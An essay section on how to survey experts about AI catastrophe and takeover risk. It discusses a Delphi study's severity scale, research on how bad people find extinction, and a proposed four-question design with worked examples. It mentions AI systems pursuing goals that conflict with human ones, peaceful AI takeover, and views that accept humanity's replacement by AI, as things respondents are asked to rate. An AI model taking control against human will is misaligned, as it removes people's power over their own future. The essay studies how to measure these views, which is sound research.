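O'Donovan and colleagues argue that AI Impacts' approach of asking experts for the probability of a catastrophe hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. An open question uncovers worries that a survey designer might not have listed, such as hype, which 5.1% of the answers mentioned. But it provides neither a probability nor a rating of how bad an outcome would be.

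### Spreading probability over levels of harm

Survey designers can also describe several levels of harm and ask how likely each one is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, did this with 272 experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

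The study covered 24 risks, and experts rated only the ones they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Catastrophic harm meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm, such as "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". Experts answered once assuming that companies and governments would do nothing new about AI risks, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective measures.

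These were the five risks with the highest average severity, on a scale where negligible is 1 and catastrophic is 5:

| Risk | Average severity, no new measures | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance of catastrophe, with measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
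| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. For AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, the chance was about 17% without new measures and 9% with them.

These numbers are much higher than those from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. But a catastrophe in the tournament required about 800 million deaths, not 1 million. Saeri and colleagues also point out that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

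The answers to this study are easier to interpret than levels of concern, because each expert said how likely each level of harm was. But average severity combines likelihood and badness again. A risk that is certain to cause "substantial" harm, the middle level, scores 3, and so does a risk with a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of catastrophe. In the table, competition and dangerous capabilities have the same average severity, but dangerous capabilities are more likely to cause a catastrophe.

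The experts also chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, and concentration of power came second with 23.5%. Both also ranked near the top for severity, but overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 8th for concern and 20th for severity.

Saeri and colleagues suggest that this mismatch may arise because risks outside an expert's field are especially prominent in their mind, or because experts care about something the severity scale doesn't fully capture. The two rankings also come from different groups, since everyone could choose any risk as a top concern but only those who knew about a risk rated its severity. The mismatch is therefore weak evidence that any individual expert's concern differed from their own severity ratings.

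### What makes two harms comparable

The designers decided what counts as a catastrophe, so the experts didn't have to. This required a value judgment about which harms are comparable, and the scale's levels imply inconsistent rates between human and financial harm. The scale puts 1 million deaths at the same level as $100 billion in losses, or $100,000 per death. The next level down, "severe", goes up to 1 million deaths or $10 billion, which is $10,000 per death. "Substantial" harm goes up to 99 casualties or $100 million, or about $1 million per casualty.

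Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian lock-in might belong at the same level as more than 100 million deaths instead of 1 million, and that small changes to the descriptions could move some risks above or below 10%. They had raised the threshold for catastrophic losses from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The change left a gap, so a $50 billion loss doesn't fit any level.

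An AI takeover that leaves people comfortable is especially hard to place on the scale. If nobody is hurt but elected governments lose all their power, an expert who thinks mainly about deaths could rate the harm as negligible, while one who thinks mainly about democracy could call it global democratic collapse and rate it as catastrophic.

The top level also ranges from just over 1 million deaths to an "existential threat to humanity", so the 17% for AI systems with conflicting goals doesn't show how likely the experts thought takeover or extinction was.

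None of the scale's ten areas of harm covers harm to AI systems. To rate the risk of mistreating AI systems, experts had to adapt the column on human and civil rights, and several said their ratings reflected uncertainty about how to do this. Saeri and colleagues left that risk out of their main charts and warned against reading its low ratings as a judgment that it is unimportant. A respondent who thinks that happy AI successors would make up for the loss of humanity would have even more trouble expressing that view, because the scale measures only harm.

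### Asking only about badness

Psychologists have studied how bad people think human extinction would be without asking how likely it is. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills nearly everyone, and a war that kills everyone. According to *Psychology of existential risk* (Schubert 2018), Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars, because they would think about the individuals who suffer and die. But he thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only extinction would take away humanity's whole future.

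In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed a total of 2,507 members of the British public, members of the American public and British students. Participants compared a future with no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills most people but allows humanity to recover, and one that kills everyone. They thought extinction needs to be prevented, but did not generally find it uniquely bad compared with the catastrophe that leaves survivors.

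More people found extinction uniquely bad when it involved less direct harm, as when everyone becomes sterile, when the question prompted them to think about long-term consequences, or when extinction meant losing a utopian future. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people otherwise focus on the immediate death and suffering. In a survey about AI, the same focus would make a peaceful takeover seem much less bad than extinction.

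The experiment didn't involve AI successors, but researchers could easily add them. Participants could compare two catastrophes that kill everyone, one that leaves the earth empty and one that leaves a flourishing AI civilisation. Someone who thinks the two are equally bad gives no weight to the successors, while someone who thinks the second is no worse than a future with no catastrophe is a fairly extreme successionist.

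*Quick polls on AGI doom*, an informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closer to asking about replacement by AI. It asked readers to choose the mildest scenario they would still consider doom. In one scenario, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) takes control without bloodshed and prevents people from settling space, while human welfare rises rapidly. One commenter counted even this as doom because of the large loss of expected value in the long-term future, but most respondents did not consider disempowerment doom.

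The respondents chose to take part and came from a community that thinks about these questions far more than most people, so the result is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. It is still informative because members of this community often use a definition of existential catastrophe that would include disempowerment. Their P(doom) figures may therefore leave out much of the probability they assign to takeover.

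The poll also shows that people find it hard to judge badness separately from likelihood. One reader objected that several of the scenarios were unrealistic, arguing that powerless people who are in the way of those in power end up dead. The poll's author replied that the question was about what counts as doom, not what is likely.

### How badness can affect a probability

Conversely, respondents may let how bad they think an event would be influence their estimate of its probability, even if the question describes the event in neutral words.

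Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, asked people what numbers they took words such as "likely" to mean in medical scenarios. The answers depended on how common and how serious the condition was, and people tended to read the same word as a higher probability when the condition was more serious. Two researchers who both call an AI takeover "unlikely" may therefore have different probabilities in mind, partly because one thinks it would be worse.

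Asking for numbers avoids that problem. AI Impacts partly did this in its question about the traits of future AI systems by attaching ranges to the words, such as 10–40% for "unlikely" and 40–60% for "even chance". But numerical estimates can depend on severity too. In *Estimating the Probability of Negative Events*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) showed participants the probability of an event in a clear visual form, so they didn't have to guess at the facts. Participants still judged a controllable event more likely when it would be extremely bad than when it would be fairly neutral.

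Harris and colleagues' explanation is that someone who underestimates the chance of a disaster may fail to prevent it, whereas overestimating it only wastes some effort, so it makes sense for an uncertain person to lean towards the higher number. AI takeover is at least partly under human control, so the same could happen in surveys about it. Someone who dreads takeover and thinks its probability is between 10% and 20% might report 20%, while someone with the same evidence who would accept takeover might report 10%.

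Nobody knows how large this effect is for AI takeover, and these experiments used much simpler events. A survey could test for it by asking a random half of respondents to rate how bad takeover would be before estimating its probability, and the other half to rate badness afterwards. If thinking about badness raises the probability estimates of people who dread takeover, their average estimate should be higher in the half that rated badness first. A correlation between probability and badness would not be enough to show the effect, because respondents' beliefs about AI systems' goals can affect both answers.

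### A set of four questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's displacement question and Carlsmith's sixth premise each separate part of the forecast from its value. A survey could go further with four questions:

1. What is the probability that, by 2100, AI systems will gain control over the world's future against or without the will of humans?
2. Suppose this happens. What is the probability that biological humans will still be alive 100 years later?
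3. How sure are you, from 0% to 100%, that AI's overall impact would be extremely bad in each of these futures: AI takes over and humans die out; AI takes over and humans survive; AI does not take over?
4. What is the probability that AI's overall impact in the long run will be extremely bad?

The first two questions are about events. The third asks for badness, and the fourth is the usual mixed question, which serves as a check on the other answers. Imagine that two respondents, Ruth and Omar, answer as follows:

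| Question | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI takeover | 20% | 80% |
| 2. Humans survive, if AI takes over | 50% | 75% |
| 3. Extremely bad if AI takes over and humans die out | 100% | 50% |
| 3. Extremely bad if AI takes over and humans survive | 60% | 15% |
| 3. Extremely bad if AI does not take over | 5% | 5% |
| 4. Extremely bad overall | 20% | 5% |

An analyst can work out what each of them should have answered to the fourth question by multiplying the probability of each future by its badness rating:

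- **Ruth:** (0.20 × 0.50 × 100%) + (0.20 × 0.50 × 60%) + (0.80 × 5%) = 10% + 6% + 4% = 20%
- **Omar:** (0.80 × 0.25 × 50%) + (0.80 × 0.75 × 15%) + (0.20 × 5%) = 10% + 9% + 1% = 20%

Ruth's and Omar's answers both imply a risk of 20%, although Omar thinks takeover is four times as likely as Ruth does. A reader who considers every takeover extremely bad can replace Ruth's and Omar's badness ratings for the two takeover futures with 100%. The risk then becomes 24% on Ruth's forecast (20% + 4%) and 81% on Omar's (80% + 1%).

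Ruth's answer to the mixed question matches the calculation, but Omar's is 15 percentage points below it. He may have been thinking of the comfortable future he considers most likely and forgotten the 20% chance that humans die out. Or he may think extinction would be less bad than his answer of 50% implies, and gave that number because a lower one looked callous. An interviewer could show him the calculation and ask which answer he wanted to change, much as the experts in the Delphi study could revise their earlier answers.

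The check could also help explain why AI Impacts' respondents gave a higher mean probability to extinction or severe disempowerment than to "extremely bad" outcomes. If respondents answered all four questions, an analyst could see whether those whose numbers seemed inconsistent thought powerlessness would be acceptable.

Answers to the third question still depend on forecasts as well as value judgments. Ruth's 60% may partly be a forecast of how AI systems would treat the survivors, and her 5% for a future without takeover is probably mostly a forecast of wars and dictatorships. More detailed descriptions of each future would reduce this problem but make the survey longer.

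### What the extra questions would cost

The four questions require six numbers, and some busy AI researchers would give up. Those who continued might be the ones most interested in AI risk. One reader of *Quick polls on AGI doom* counted 25 question marks in the poll and complained that a proper response would take many hours. A large survey can reduce the burden by giving the questions to only some of its participants, as AI Impacts already does with many topics. A quarter of its 2023 sample would have been nearly 700 people, slightly more than answered its question about the loss of control.

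Many respondents would also find the questions about badness unfamiliar. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts have had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. Some will never have thought about whether a world run by happy AI systems would be a loss. Experiments by Schubert and colleagues suggest that a single sentence about the long-term future could change their answers. A survey designer might therefore give different groups different descriptions and report how much the ratings differ.

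A published badness rating might look like a settled opinion even if the respondent formed it a few seconds before answering. This isn't a reason to prefer the mixed question, because anyone who answers that question has to make the same judgment without help.

Conditional questions are also hard to answer for people who think the condition is very unlikely. A sceptic who gives takeover a 0.1% chance has to imagine a world he considers absurd to say whether people would survive in it. His answer hardly affects his own implied risk, but a reader who thinks takeover is likely might want to use it. It would be sensible for surveys to let him answer "don't know".

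People can also give inconsistent answers to familiar questions. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents as a group gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116, even though an occupation seems to consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ by about 70 years. So a gap of 15 percentage points between two of Omar's answers doesn't necessarily reveal his hidden values.

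Some respondents may not want to admit that they would accept human extinction. Anonymity helps, but an academic may still worry that a colleague will recognise her from her answers about her job and country. Researchers sometimes study unpopular opinions with a list experiment, which estimates how many people hold a view without anyone having to state it openly. Half the respondents see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus "I would accept the replacement of humanity by AI". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the first group averages 2.00 and the second averages 2.06, about 6% of people accept replacement.

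However, the method needs a very large sample. With 1,300 respondents and answers that typically vary by about one statement, the estimate would have a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points, which is too large to reliably distinguish between the 1% and the 10% at the two ends of Critch's range. The method also estimates only a share for the whole group, so an analyst couldn't use it to correct individual answers.

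If Omar conceals his values in both the badness ratings and the mixed question, his answers may agree and pass the check. His 80% for takeover and 75% for survival could still be honest, and readers could combine them with their own judgment of how bad each future would be.
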